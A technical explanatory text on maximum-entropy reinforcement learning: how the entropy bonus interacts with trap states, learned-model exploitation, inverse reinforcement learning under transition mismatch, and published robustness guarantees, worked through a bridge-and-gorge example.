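The improvement is large, although on Hopper it varied widely between training runs. But success means only avoiding failure, so it includes some Hopper policies that, at high temperatures, stood still and collected the reward for a healthy posture.

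Massiani and colleagues prove that as the temperature rises, the fenced policy approaches the one that maximizes entropy and ignores the reward. On the fenced grid, an agent that starts on the left and follows that policy heads for the top-left corner instead of the target. A high enough temperature therefore prevents the agent from completing the task if the only way to the goal runs through places with few safe actions. The vehicle and the quadrotor probably have the same problem, since few actions are safe anywhere in their task.

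### How the two findings fit together

Both results follow from the entropy bonus that a policy gives up by staying safe. Where only a fraction $f$ of the actions is safe, this loss is at least $\alpha \log(1/f)$ per step compared with choosing uniformly among all actions. In the toy problem one action in ten is safe, so the minimum loss is $2.3\alpha$. Next to the fenced cliff three in four are safe, so it is $0.29\alpha$. In both cases the agent avoids the states where its safe actions are restricted. On the grid it can go around them and still reach the target, but in the toy problem the only alternative is failure.

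A large failure penalty helps only if it applies to the dead end that attracts the agent. In the toy problem, the −20 penalty applies to missing the narrow interval, and increasing it changes nothing. Lowering the reward in the bad state from −1 to −1.31 is enough to make the good state preferable. The pendulum and Hopper had large explicit penalties for failure. The vehicle and quadrotor had only penalties at each step, such as the distance from a moving target, so the penalty for drifting off course built up gradually while the bonus continued.

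The amount the agent can collect after failing also differed. The pendulum's torque can take any value between −2 and 2, so its entropy is at most $\log 4$ per step, the same maximum as for four discrete moves. Ending the episode at failure removed up to $139\alpha$ of future bonus, which at a temperature of 1 could exceed the explicit penalty of 90.

SAC's choice of the bad state in the toy problem is a mistake only if the agent's actions are reliable enough. Suppose that a disturbance makes the agent miss the narrow interval with probability $m$. The good state is then worth $1 - 21m$ on average, which is below the bad state's certain −1 once $m$ exceeds 9.5%.

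This also affects the choice of remedy. Lowering the temperature during training would make a trap less attractive, but Massiani and colleagues advise against it when robustness to action noise matters. SACLite ignores future entropy, which removes the attraction of the gorge but would also leave the agent no reason to keep away from a fence. If the cliff were open and falling carried a penalty, the agent should still keep some distance, because its value estimates, like SARSA's, include the falls that its own random actions would cause.

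## What goes wrong when the assumed transitions are not the true ones

The entropy bonus can cause failures even when the agent's model is perfect. A wrong model is a separate problem, and keeping the transitions fixed does nothing to solve it.

Suppose the nominal model gives the bridge a slip probability of 0.01, the true probability is 0.3, and the temperature is 1. Under the nominal model, the action values are −0.2 for the bridge and −3 for the road, so the policy takes the bridge with probability $1/(1+\exp(-2.8))$, or 94%. The model predicts an average return of −0.36 per trip, but the actual average is −5.8, and 28% of trips end in the gorge. A policy computed with the true slip probability would take the bridge on only 5% of trips and average −3.14.

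Neither of the earlier mechanisms explains this. The exact posterior policy would cross only slightly more often, on 95% of trips, because assuming good luck changes little when the model's risk is only 1%. An ordinary planner with no entropy bonus would always cross and average −6.

### How far a wrong model can mislead

The simulation lemma is a standard bound on how much a policy's value can differ between two models. Let $\delta$ be the largest total-variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true and nominal next-state distributions. Total-variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move between outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. For the bridge, this distance is 0.29.

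Take one fixed policy, with value $V$ under the true transitions $p$ and $\hat V$ under the nominal ones $\hat p$. The rewards are the same in both models and cancel, so the difference at any state is an average over the policy's actions of

$$\gamma\,E_p[V - \hat V] + \gamma\,\big(E_p[\hat V] - E_{\hat p}[\hat V]\big).$$

The left-hand term carries over the error from later states. The other term is the new error from this step. It is largest when the misplaced probability moves from the best next state to the worst, so it is at most $\gamma\delta R$, where $R$ is the range of $\hat V$ from its lowest to its highest value. If $D$ is the largest difference at any state, then $D \le \gamma D + \gamma\delta R$, and therefore

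$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta\,R}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the bound in nearly this form, with the largest possible value in place of $R$. The bound also holds for soft values, because a fixed policy's entropy bonus in a given state is the same under either model.

Trap states make the error large by making $R$ large. The bridge example has one decision and no discounting, so the error in the value of crossing is $0.29 \times 20 = 5.8$, the gap between −0.2 and −6. If a fall cost only 5, the same mistake about the planks would shift the value by 1.45, and crossing would average −1.5, which still beats the road.

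The contrast is larger in a long task. For example, a path might give a reward of 1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the model might omit a 1% chance of slipping at each step. Under the model, the path's value is 100. Its true value is about 95 if a slip means five steps without reward before the agent is back on the path, and about 50 if the agent can never get back.

For the version with the trap, the bound allows an error of 99, twice the actual one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace the slack to the recursion, which lets the model misplace a fresh $\delta$ of probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the two models' state distributions instead. At least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains. For rewards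 between 0 and 1 this gives

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which is 49.7 in the example. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound is possible, and their worst case is a trap: one state pays 1 forever, another pays nothing forever, and only one of the models includes the chance of dropping from the good state into the bad one.

The overlap is also the agent's chance of survival. With a missed risk of 1% per step, 90% of agents are still on the path after 10 steps, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300, so a short trial would probably not reveal the risk. Lobel and Parr point out that the missed risk acts like a heavier discount, here 0.98 per step instead of 0.99, so the agent plans for a future about twice as long as the one it has.

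When the agent also optimizes its policy on the wrong model, the possible loss doubles, because the model's value estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one.

### Why optimization finds the errors

An error in the transition model about a bridge that nobody wants to cross does no harm. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) accounts for this with a version of the bound that averages the transition error over the states and actions the policy visits in the learned model. But a planner uses the model to choose its policy, so the errors it encounters are not a representative sample.

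Suppose ten bridges each have a true slip probability of 0.3, and a planner uses the slip frequencies from ten recorded crossings of each bridge as its model. These estimates are right on average. A bridge looks better than the road if its record shows at most one slip, so with one bridge the planner makes the wrong choice 15% of the time. With ten, there is an 80% chance that at least one looks better than the road, and the planner then picks the one that happened to have the fewest slips. Adding bridges makes the planner choose wrongly more often, even though each estimate is as accurate as before.

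Overly pessimistic errors have less effect than overly optimistic ones. An agent that mistakes a safe bridge for a dangerous one takes the road and loses at most 3, but if it mistakes a dangerous bridge for a safe one, it crosses and may lose 20. A learned model is therefore least reliable in the states the policy favors most, particularly if the people who supplied the data had good reason to avoid them.

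Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026), which aims to repair it using preferences, describes it as the central vulnerability of planning with learned models. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that average accuracy is the wrong target, since a model can be 99% accurate and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They train the model against an adversary that looks for the policy whose real and predicted values differ most. Finding that policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the model's one-step error, measured by a learned critic. In their control experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to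 the best real performance. However, the method has to collect real data where the adversary goes, so if the adversary goes into a gorge, collecting the data requires a real fall.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a model can be wrong and still rank all policies correctly. It calls two models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The nominal and true models of the bridge are exploitable, because the crossing scores 2.8 higher than the road under the nominal model and 3 lower under the true one. The paper proves that such a pair exists for practically any two models that do not rank all policies identically, even among near-optimal policies. The reversal may be tiny, though, so the result is less serious than it sounds.

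A second theorem covers reversals by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models. With rewards between 0 and 1, none can occur if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a transition error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends it to 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate.

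Exploitation did not appear in one case. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum and found only small differences. It suggests that the short planning horizon and replanning at every step probably kept them small. Replanning corrects the course after an unexpected transition, which helps with a pendulum but not once the agent is in a trap state.

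### One objective for the model and the policy

The usual practice is to train the model for accuracy and the policy for reward. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train both to maximize one objective, a lower bound on the return in the real environment. They get it from control as inference with a different definition of success: the probability that a trajectory solves the task is proportional to its return $R$, which must be positive, and not to the exponential of the return. For a single decision, with learned transitions $q$ and real transitions $p$, the bound is

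$$\log E_p[R] \;\ge\; E_q[\log R] - \mathrm{KL}(q,p).$$

The learned transitions that maximize the right-hand side are optimistic. If we add 21 to every return in the bridge example, getting home over the bridge is worth 21, the road 18 and the gorge 1. When the true slip probability is 0.3, the best learned model has a slip probability of $0.3 \times 1/15$, or 2%. The agent still takes the road, because after the penalty for departing from the real transitions, the bridge scores $\log 15$, exactly the logarithm of its true expected return, and the road scores $\log 18$. Taking the logarithm of the return cancels the exponential that made the exact posterior policy reckless.

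So the learned models are optimistic by design, and the bound holds only if the policy's returns include the penalty. An agent that used the 2% model with the original returns would value the bridge at 20.6 and cross it.

Tests on small problems confirmed this. In a grid where noise pushed the agent in random directions, the learned model predicted pushes towards the goal, and the method learned faster than Q-learning with the correct model. The method's objective always stayed below the true return. An earlier method, VMBPO, omits the logarithm, and its objective overestimated the return. In a three-state problem, VMBPO chose the state with the slightly higher reward, from which wind blew the agent away half the time, and got a lower return than the new method.

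The penalty also protected the agent against a crude model. Eysenbach and colleagues forced the model to make the same predictions for whole blocks of nine cells, so it missed the obstacles inside them. They estimated the penalty with a classifier trained to tell real transitions from predicted ones. The agent avoided places where the predictions looked false, but without the penalty it tried to walk through a wall.

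On simulated robots, however, the penalty discouraged exploration and hurt performance, so Eysenbach and colleagues removed it from the policy's reward and kept only the new way of training the model. This version has no guarantee, but it did about as well as MBPO, a standard model-based method, on three locomotion tasks and better on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates became very large, which suggests model exploitation, while the new method's remained more accurate. But the new method's models still had errors that favoured the robot. In one, a puck slid towards the gripper before contact, and in another, a running robot was more likely to stay upright after tripping. Such errors may speed up learning in a simulator that restarts after every fall, but a robot that can't get up again should not rely on them.

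### Learning rewards from someone in a different environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a transition model to infer rewards from behaviour. The maximum-entropy version can go wrong even if that model is correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that ordinary entropy, taken over whole trajectories, also includes the randomness of the environment, which introduces a risk-seeking bias. Causal entropy avoids this bias by including only the randomness of the actions.

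Transition mismatch is a separate problem. Suppose a demonstrator lives near a sound bridge with a slip probability of 0.01 and crosses on 94% of trips, as the softmax policy does. A learner observes this but assumes a slip probability of 0.3, which is correct for its own bridge. If the learner knows every reward except the penalty for falling, it infers from the observed odds that the slip probability times the penalty is 0.2. It then concludes that the penalty is 0.67 instead of 20. With that estimate, the learner also crosses its own bridge on 94% of trips and averages a reward of −5.8 per trip.

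A slightly wrong slip probability would do little harm here. With 0.011 instead of 0.01, the inferred penalty would be 18.2. But Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors are not harmless in general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies identically. If the assumed transitions differ at all from the true ones, MaxEnt inference cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, and two reward functions that far apart have almost nothing in common.

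This happens because a change to the rewards can have no effect on behaviour under one set of transitions but a large effect under another. Suppose the reward for getting home over the bridge falls by 1 and the reward for the gorge rises by 99. At a slip probability of 0.01, the average reward for crossing stays the same, and so does the demonstrator's behaviour. At 0.3, the average rises by 29. At 0.011 it rises by only 0.1, but a learner that considers all reward functions must also allow for the same change multiplied by a million, which would raise the average by 100,000. The earlier learner avoided this problem because only one reward was unknown. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the candidate rewards may help, provided the true one is still among them. Misjudging the demonstrator's temperature, by contrast, does not affect the inferred ranking of policies.

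A learner that only wants to perform well has better prospects than one that wants to know the true reward. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study a learner that knows its own transitions and sees how often the expert visits each state. It looks for the most random policy that visits states equally often. Compared with a learner whose expert shares its transitions, it loses at most

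$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, d,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $d$ is twice the total-variation distance between the two sets of transitions. This is the value-error bound again, with the widest possible range of values. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a 1% mismatch already permits a loss of 198 out of a conceivable 200.

Sometimes no policy can match how often the expert visits each state. If a bridge fails on 30% of the learner's crossings but less often for the expert, the learner cannot cross as often as the expert and also fall as rarely. Viano and colleagues give a condition for when a matching policy exists.

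In the central example, the learner can match the expert's state visits, but doing so lowers its return. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and another leads to a state that gives −1 at every step forever. The good action always works for the learner, but in the expert's environment it fails with probability $\epsilon$ and leads to the bad state. The expert always chooses the good action, so to match its visits to the bad state, the learner must choose the bad action with probability $\epsilon$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this reduces the learner's return from 9 to 7.2.

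The remedy is to train the learner in a two-player game, where an opponent takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. This is a limited form of planning against the worst plausible transitions. In this example, if the opponent takes over with probability $\epsilon$, it accounts for all the visits to the bad state, the learner's own policy always picks the good action, and the loss disappears. However, the two-player method's general bound is looser than the standard method's.

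Viano and colleagues tested the standard and two-player methods on five grid worlds, one with more complicated rewards. Noise sent the agent to a random cell with a probability of 0 to 0.2 for the expert and 0 to 0.1 for the learner. The standard method got worse as the expert's noise increased, while the two-player method stayed close to a policy computed from the true rewards. The two-player method sometimes did slightly worse when the expert had little noise. A version of it for continuous states also beat its standard counterpart. These results use the best opponent strength among those tried. An opponent that was too weak didn't protect the learner enough from the mismatch, and one that was too strong made it needlessly cautious, so choosing the strength still requires a rough idea of how large the mismatch is.

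### Demonstrations under several sets of transitions

More recent work tries to recover rewards that remain valid when the transitions change, for example by observing the same expert in more than one environment. On the bridge, demonstrations at slip probabilities of 0.01 and 0.3 give two equations, enough to find separate rewards for home and the gorge. Demonstrations at 0.01 and 0.02 would also give two, but any error in the observed odds would affect the inferred difference between the rewards 29 times as strongly. More generally, *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that the more the two experts' transitions differ, by a geometric measure, the better the inferred reward transfers.

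Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates. The learner first tries each available set of transitions, then picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss from using the inferred reward then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If behaviour in a new environment depends on parts of the reward that none of the available transitions reveal, an additional error remains there however many demonstrations the learner sees.

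The test used random problems with 20 states and ten available sets of transitions. The table gives the worst loss across 1,000 new sets of transitions after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. "Even" means that rewards transferred about equally poorly between all pairs of training environments, and "uneven" means that some pairs were much more alike than others.

| How the learner used the demonstrations | Even | Uneven |
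|---|---|---|
| Chose the transitions actively from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Took each set of transitions in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred rewards from one set of transitions | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied actions from one set of transitions | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Rewards inferred from a single environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions, which undercuts a common argument for inferring rewards. In a second test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The active method often picked mazes where the goal could not be reached, because an expert who wanders at random there shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same.

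Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows the transitions in each environment, so their method handles differences between known models, not errors in them. The same distinction matters for *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026), which solves for the values in the old and new environments together instead of first estimating the reward and then planning with it. This removes the main effect of estimation errors in the old environment, and tests on a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the theory. Other methods filter the data. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) describes one that discards demonstrations the learner's body could not carry out.

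The demonstrator may also have the wrong model. Someone who crosses a rotten bridge may not mind falling or may believe that the bridge is sound. An observer cannot tell which from the crossings alone, because they reveal only the product of the believed risk and the penalty. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate the expert's rewards and beliefs about the transitions together, with a prior on how accurate those beliefs are. The resulting policies were robust when the prior assumed a highly accurate expert. A plausible reason is that if the expert knows the terrain, the routes it never takes are probably bad, so the learner becomes cautious where it has no data.

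## How much robustness the entropy bonus provides by itself

When the agent's model is wrong, random actions can limit the damage because the agent doesn't always take the action that looks best under its model. Suppose again that the nominal slip probability is 0.01 and the true one is 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the fixed-transition MaxEnt policy crosses the bridge on 94% of trips and averages −5.8. At a temperature of 5, it crosses on 64% and averages −4.9. If the model had been right, the same increase in temperature would have lowered the average from −0.4 to −1.2. No temperature could raise the average above −4.5, which is the average from choosing by coin toss, because the softmax never makes the worse-looking action more likely than the better-looking one.

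Researchers had long suspected that MaxEnt policies are robust to changed conditions in ways that go beyond this simple hedging. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) gave the first proofs, one for changed rewards and one for changed transitions.

### A guarantee about rewards

Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then replaces the rewards $r$ with altered rewards $\tilde r$. For a single decision at a temperature of 1, the opponent has to respect the limit

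$$\sum_a \exp\big(r(a) - \tilde r(a)\big) \le 1.$$

Eysenbach and Levine prove that the lowest expected reward the opponent can force is the MaxEnt objective itself:

$$\min_{\tilde r}\, E_\pi[\tilde r] = E_\pi[r] + \mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

The opponent does this by setting $\tilde r(a) = r(a) - \log \pi(a)$. The sum in the limit then equals the sum of the policy's probabilities, which is one. Any other permitted choice gives the agent more reward, by at least a KL divergence. In longer tasks, the limit applies on average over the states the agent visits.

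Eysenbach and Levine's worked example is a bandit whose two arms give rewards of 2 and 1. The MaxEnt policy pulls the better arm 73% of the time, and the opponent's best reply is to set both rewards to 2.31. This worst case is better for the agent than the original problem. The original rewards are not in the permitted set, because with $\tilde r = r$ the sum is 2. They acknowledge that MaxEnt learning is not robust for the reward it trains on. They also find, to their surprise, that raising the temperature shrinks the set of permitted rewards.

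Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, trace both oddities to a constant. They replace the entropy bonus with the penalty that G-learning uses, $\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the policy and a uniform choice among the $n$ actions, which lowers the objective by $\alpha \log n$ per step. The opponent's limit becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_a \exp\Big(\frac{r(a) - \tilde r(a)}{\alpha}\Big) \le 1,$$

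which the original rewards satisfy. The set now grows with the temperature, as one would expect.

| | Better arm | Worse arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2 | 1 |
| Probability under the MaxEnt policy | 73% | 27% |
| Worst-case reward with the entropy bonus | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| Worst-case reward with the KL penalty | 1.62 | 1.62 |

With the KL penalty, the policy earns at least 1.62 on average for every reward in the set. Always pulling the better arm guarantees only 1.31, because the opponent could concentrate on that arm. At a temperature of 2, the guarantee covers more reward functions but falls to 1.56.

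In both versions the opponent leaves the agent indifferent between the arms. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this also holds in longer tasks, for every action the best policy uses, and that the reduction in each action's reward equals its advantage. In their grid world, the agent earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. The policy's occasional wrong moves hedge against such a change.

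However, the limit requires the opponent to offset cuts with increases. If the road's return stays the same, any drop in the bridge's return breaks the limit, whatever the temperature. Rotten planks lower the expected return of crossing by 5.8 and leave the road's return unchanged, so the guarantee does not cover them.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a version that does. They allow the opponent an additional budget $\varepsilon$ and subtract it from the guaranteed return. At a temperature of 1, covering the rotten planks takes a budget of 5.1, and the policy's guaranteed average is then −5.94. Its actual average is −5.83, so the guarantee is correct, but it does not keep the agent off the bridge.

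A designer can also start from a list of reward functions the agent may face and look for a training reward whose guarantee covers them all. Eysenbach and Levine tried this on ten bandit problems, each with five arms and five possible reward functions. Their policies achieved on average 91% of the best possible worst-case reward. Choosing the arm with the highest minimum reward achieved 56%, and choosing an arm at random achieved 60%.

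### The bound for changed transitions

The theorem about transitions requires positive rewards and a different training reward, which Eysenbach and Levine call pessimistic:

$$\bar r(s_t,a_t) = \frac{1}{T}\log r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t).$$

The last term is the entropy of the next state under the nominal model. It is a bonus for actions with random outcomes, on the reasoning that an opponent would find these harder to exploit. If every action has equally random outcomes, the term is constant and can be left out.

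The guarantee applies to an uncertainty set, the collection of transition models against which the policy must perform well. A model $\tilde p$ belongs to the set if

$$E\Big[\sum_t \log \sum_{a',\,s'} \frac{p(s' \mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s' \mid s_t,a')}\Big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the expectation is over trajectories of the policy under the nominal transitions $p$. The ratio is large when $\tilde p$ makes a normally likely outcome rare. Making a normally rare outcome common is cheap by comparison, which suits the bridge example. With a nominal slip probability of 0.01 and a true one of 0.3, the inner sum, including 1 for the road, is 2.45. For the unchanged model it is 3, so any set that contains the nominal model also contains the rotten bridge.

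The proof converts changed transitions into changed rewards. The expected return $R$ under $\tilde p$ equals an expectation under $p$ in which each trajectory's return is multiplied by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log E_{\tilde p}[R] \;\ge\; E_p\Big[\log R + \sum_t \log \frac{\tilde p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}{p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)}\Big].$$

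The log-ratios now act like an opponent's changes to the reward, and the argument for rewards turns the worst of them into entropy. With $J(\pi;p,\bar r)$ for the MaxEnt objective under the nominal transitions and the pessimistic reward, the published result is

$$\min_{\tilde p} J(\pi;\tilde p,r) \;\ge\; T\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)\big).$$

This inequality omits the budget. Replacing the limit on the opponent with a penalty subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the exponent, and the similar bound by Ashlag and colleagues includes that term. Without it, the inequality can fail. For example, suppose a one-step task has two actions that both give a reward of 1 and lead to the same next state. The pessimistic reward is zero, so the best policy is uniform and the right-hand side is 2, but the agent always earns 1, or 1.69 counting its entropy bonus.

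The correction changes what policy entropy can achieve. Eysenbach and Levine show that the budget $\varepsilon$ is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, and conclude that a higher temperature gives a larger uncertainty set. But a larger $\varepsilon$ also lowers the guaranteed return. With $n$ actions, even the nominal model uses at least $\log n$ of the budget per step, and no policy's entropy per step can exceed $\log n$. Their lower bound on the budget therefore doesn't show that the set contains any other model.

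In the example with Gaussian noise, the opponent may push the next state sideways only if it also makes the noise larger, because the divergence is infinite if the noise stays the same. The set of allowed changes therefore excludes a constant push, such as an unmodelled crosswind, even though this is an ordinary kind of transition mismatch.

### Training on the pessimistic reward and on the original one

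For the bridge, we again add 21 to every return to make them all positive. Apart from the entropy bonus for the agent's own choice, crossing then scores $(1-e)\log 21 + \mathcal{H}(e)$, where $\mathcal{H}(e)$ is the entropy of slipping or not, and the road scores $\log 18$. At the nominal slip probability of 0.01, crossing scores 3.07 and the road scores 2.89, so the policy crosses on 54% of trips. With the rotten planks, it averages −4.6. The corrected theorem guarantees −4.8 with a budget just large enough to include the rotten bridge.

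That beats the −5.8 of ordinary MaxEnt training, but only because the policy chooses almost at random, not because it is cautious. The logarithm compresses returns of 0 and −3 into scores that differ by only 0.15, so a temperature of 1 is now high relative to the differences in score. The entropy of the next state also makes the bridge more attractive when it is slightly slippery. With the logarithm alone, the policy would prefer the road once the slip probability passed 0.05. With both terms, it prefers the bridge up to about 0.23, compared with 0.15 for a risk-neutral planner. The entropy of the next state differs between the bridge and the road, so leaving it out would change the policy.

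The theorem gives no such guarantee for training on the original reward. Eysenbach and Levine point out that ordinary MaxEnt training still solves some robust problem, but for a different reward. To find that reward, treat the original $r$ as if it were already the pessimistic version and solve for the reward behind it. For a single decision the result is

$$r' = \exp(r - \mathcal{H}(s' \mid s,a)).$$

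On the bridge, this gives the success probabilities from control as inference, apart from a factor close to one. A bridge that fails 30% of the time still scores about 0.7, compared with 0.05 for the road. The guaranteed quantity can therefore stay high while the average return falls sharply.

### Changed masses, new obstacles and a moved hole

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. They mention no pessimistic reward in their experimental details, so the results concern MaxEnt training as practitioners normally use it. The MaxEnt agents in the first four tests below used SAC.

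| Change after training | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different body masses on simulated robots | SAC at high and low temperatures; two methods built for robustness | High temperature at least matched the purpose-built methods |
| Obstacle between a puck and its goal | Temperatures of 0.01 and 0.00001 | Higher temperature often found a way round; lower almost always hit the obstacle |
| Button that appears nearer or further away | Temperatures of 10 and practically 0 | Higher temperature succeeded more often |
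| Puck displaced in a random direction at step 20 | Several temperatures | Only the highest coped with larger displacements |
| Hole for a peg moved in the worst direction | MaxEnt and standard learning | Only MaxEnt succeeded at 1.5 and 2 cm |

In the peg task, an optimization algorithm searched for the most harmful shift for each policy. Both policies succeeded almost every time with small shifts, and neither could solve the task when the shift exceeded 2 cm. In the puck test, the temperature mattered a great deal once the puck moved. All the policies performed well before that, so a designer who checks only the original task would see no reason to prefer a high temperature. There is also no standard value to copy, since the "high" temperature in the button task was a thousand times that in the obstacle task.

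The body-mass comparison has a weakness, because the two purpose-built methods extend a learning algorithm older than SAC. Eysenbach and Levine tested whether larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration would close the gap. These changes mostly did not help, but with larger networks one of the purpose-built methods became the best on Hopper for large changes in mass. Comparing temperatures within SAC is a cleaner test of the entropy bonus.

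In another experiment, on four simulated robots, only policies trained with MaxEnt learning did well when evaluated under the worst-case reward. This result is nearly circular, because the worst-case reward is $r - \log \pi$, and MaxEnt learning maximizes the average of that quantity.

The entropy bonus can make a policy more robust than adding noise to a fixed plan would. In a navigation task with costly regions, Eysenbach and Levine's MaxEnt policy acted almost deterministically in the narrow part and more randomly in the open part. When they then added an L-shaped wall to the open part, the MaxEnt policy often got around it, while the standard policy always hit it. Adding enough noise to get the standard policy around the wall also sent it into the costly regions.

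The MaxEnt agent succeeded in these tests because it had learned several ways to complete the task and at least one still worked. An agent that divides its trips evenly among five routes fails on one trip in five when one route closes. But routes can also fail together, as ten paths across a frozen lake might if the model is wrong about the ice, and then having several gives no protection.

What happens on a closed route also matters. A puck that hits a wall is still on the table, and the agent can try again after a peg misses the hole, because those episodes lasted up to 200 steps and ended early only on success. Some of the measured robustness is therefore probably trial-and-error search. If the closed route ends in a trap state, the agent fails that trip regardless of its other options. Massiani and colleagues found that MaxEnt policies keep their distance from failure, but that finding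 concerns disturbed actions, not closed routes.

### Why transition errors need a penalty that depends on values

The entropy bonus depends only on how the agent spreads its actions, but the harm from a transition error also depends on the range of values, as in the simulation lemma. A deeper gorge makes the same error more harmful without changing the entropy of a given policy.

Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, make this precise. They start with the rewards and transitions against which the agent needs protection and derive the penalty that provides it. If the only uncertainty is about rewards, a penalty on the policy is enough. If the transitions are uncertain too, each state needs a penalty of

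$$c_r\,\|\pi(\cdot \mid s)\| + c_p\,\gamma\,\|V\|\,\|\pi(\cdot \mid s)\|,$$

where $c_r$ and $c_p$ are the sizes of the possible errors in rewards and transitions, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of a sum of squares. For the policy, this is 1 when one action is certain and smallest when all actions are equally likely. The first term therefore favours random actions much as entropy does. The second also contains the values $V$ of all states, because an error in the transitions shifts the expected next value by the sum of each probability change times the value of that state.

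Ashlag and colleagues prove that no penalty or bonus can avoid this dependence. Suppose a term that depends only on the policy and the nominal transitions accounted exactly for the worst case over some uncertainty set. If every state and action gives the same reward, the return is the same under any transitions, so the term would have to be zero. Since the term does not depend on the reward, it would be zero in every other task too. The proof rules out only an exact match, so lower bounds like the one in the previous theorem are still possible.

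Using a penalty is faster than the usual robust method, which solves a separate optimization problem for the worst transitions at every update. On a grid of 25 cells, Derman and colleagues computed the robust value of a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the usual method, and got the same answer. Finding the best policy took 0.03 seconds with the penalty, up to 118.6 seconds with the usual method, and 0.01 seconds with ordinary planning. These tests did not measure how well the policies performed after the transitions changed.

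However, the method is proven to converge only when $c_p$ is below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{S})$, where $S$ is the number of states. With 25 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is about 0.002, far too small for the rotten bridge. Measuring errors differently can remove the dependence on $S$ but not on $\gamma$. The method also allows for errors that make the probabilities no longer add up to one, so raising the value of every state by the same amount increases the penalty, even though no real transition error would do more harm than before.

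In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to continuous tasks and to an algorithm that learns without a model. They repeat that penalizing only the policy does not account for uncertain transitions.

### Spreading visits across states

The table of experiments suggests another way to increase robustness: reward the agent for using different routes instead of hoping that random actions produce them. Ashlag and colleagues study a bonus for state entropy,

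$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(d^\pi),$$

where $d^\pi$ is the distribution of states the agent visits over time. Policy entropy can be high even if the agent only wobbles along a single route, and a large obstacle on that route then stops it. To get high state entropy, the agent has to cover more ground.

State entropy also corresponds to an opponent who changes rewards. The opponent for policy entropy responds to the action probabilities in each state, while the one for state entropy responds to how often the agent visits each state and can target the states it visits most. As the temperature approaches zero, a budget of $\varepsilon$ limits the reward reduction in every state. As the temperature grows, the budget limits only the average reduction across states, so the opponent can concentrate its changes in a few of them.

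For transitions, Ashlag and colleagues prove that the expected return is at least

$$\exp\Big(E[\log r] + \alpha\big(\mathcal{H}(d^\pi) - \log S\big) - \varepsilon\Big)$$

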